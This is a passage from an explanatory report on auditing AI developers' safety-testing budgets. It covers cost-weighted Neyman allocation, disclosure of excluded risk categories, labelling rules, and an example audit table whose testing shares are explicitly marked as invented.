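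Allocating tests in proportion to each use's score also requires every test to cost the same, which is rarely true. If costs differ, the evaluator divides each score by the square root of the use's cost per test. If two uses have the same score but one's tests cost 100 times as much, that use should get a tenth as many tests but ten times as much money. An auditor could call it neglected or favoured, depending on whether they counted tests or money, although the allocation is the best possible for estimating the total.

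Finally, the formula assumes that the tests are a random sample of real conversations within each use and that the grader scores them correctly. It therefore suits methods such as deployment simulation much better than red-teaming. A developer could use Neyman allocation to divide its budget for measuring everyday harm and set aside another amount for stress tests, though the formula can't determine how large that amount should be.

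### What an auditor should publish

The auditor first publishes the full list of categories, including any left out and the reasons for leaving them out. Developers often omit these reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that developers typically monitor two to four areas of risk, and that only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% for explaining their exclusions. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk but don't explain how the risks they exclude fail to meet them.

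*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading companies, sets a better example. It checks its list against the 300 most recent cases in the AI Incident Database. The list covered all except those that didn't involve leading general-purpose models, such as crashes by self-driving cars, and those without very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book. The proposal also states that it wasn't designed to cover the ways AI reshapes institutions and incentives. A check like this can reveal a missing category only if somebody has recorded harms of that kind.

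Readers also need the rules for sorting tests and incidents, because a second person might sort them differently. Allmendinger and colleagues released their coding instructions and had two AI models independently label a sample of incidents. The models' agreement on the type of risk was 0.88 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect. An auditor could do the same for tests and publish how often the two sets of labels differed.

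The audit should state the unit of testing effort next to every figure, and ideally use two units. It should also use at least two measures of harm, since privacy looked over-tested with one set of real incidents and under-tested with the other. Each ratio should come with a range, and the auditor should say whether the range covers only chance or also doubts about severity and missing reports.

A few rows from the imaginary developer's audit might look like this. The testing shares are still invented, and the ranges for the tracker reflect only chance:

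| Category | Invented share of staff time | Tracker: share of incidents | Tracker: ratio | *RiskNet*: share of incidents | *RiskNet*: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 4% | 11.5% to 14.9% | 0.27 to 0.35 | 11% to 17% | 0.24 to 0.36 |
| Privacy and security | 10% | 6.2% to 8.9% | 1.1 to 1.6 | 15% | 0.67 |
| Job applicants who never learn that a biased program rejected them | 0.5%, from the 12% for discrimination | No data | None | No data | None |

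The bottom row has no ratio, but it shows that the developer spends something on a problem nobody has counted. A developer that spent nothing on it would have to print a zero in the second column, and readers could ask about it.
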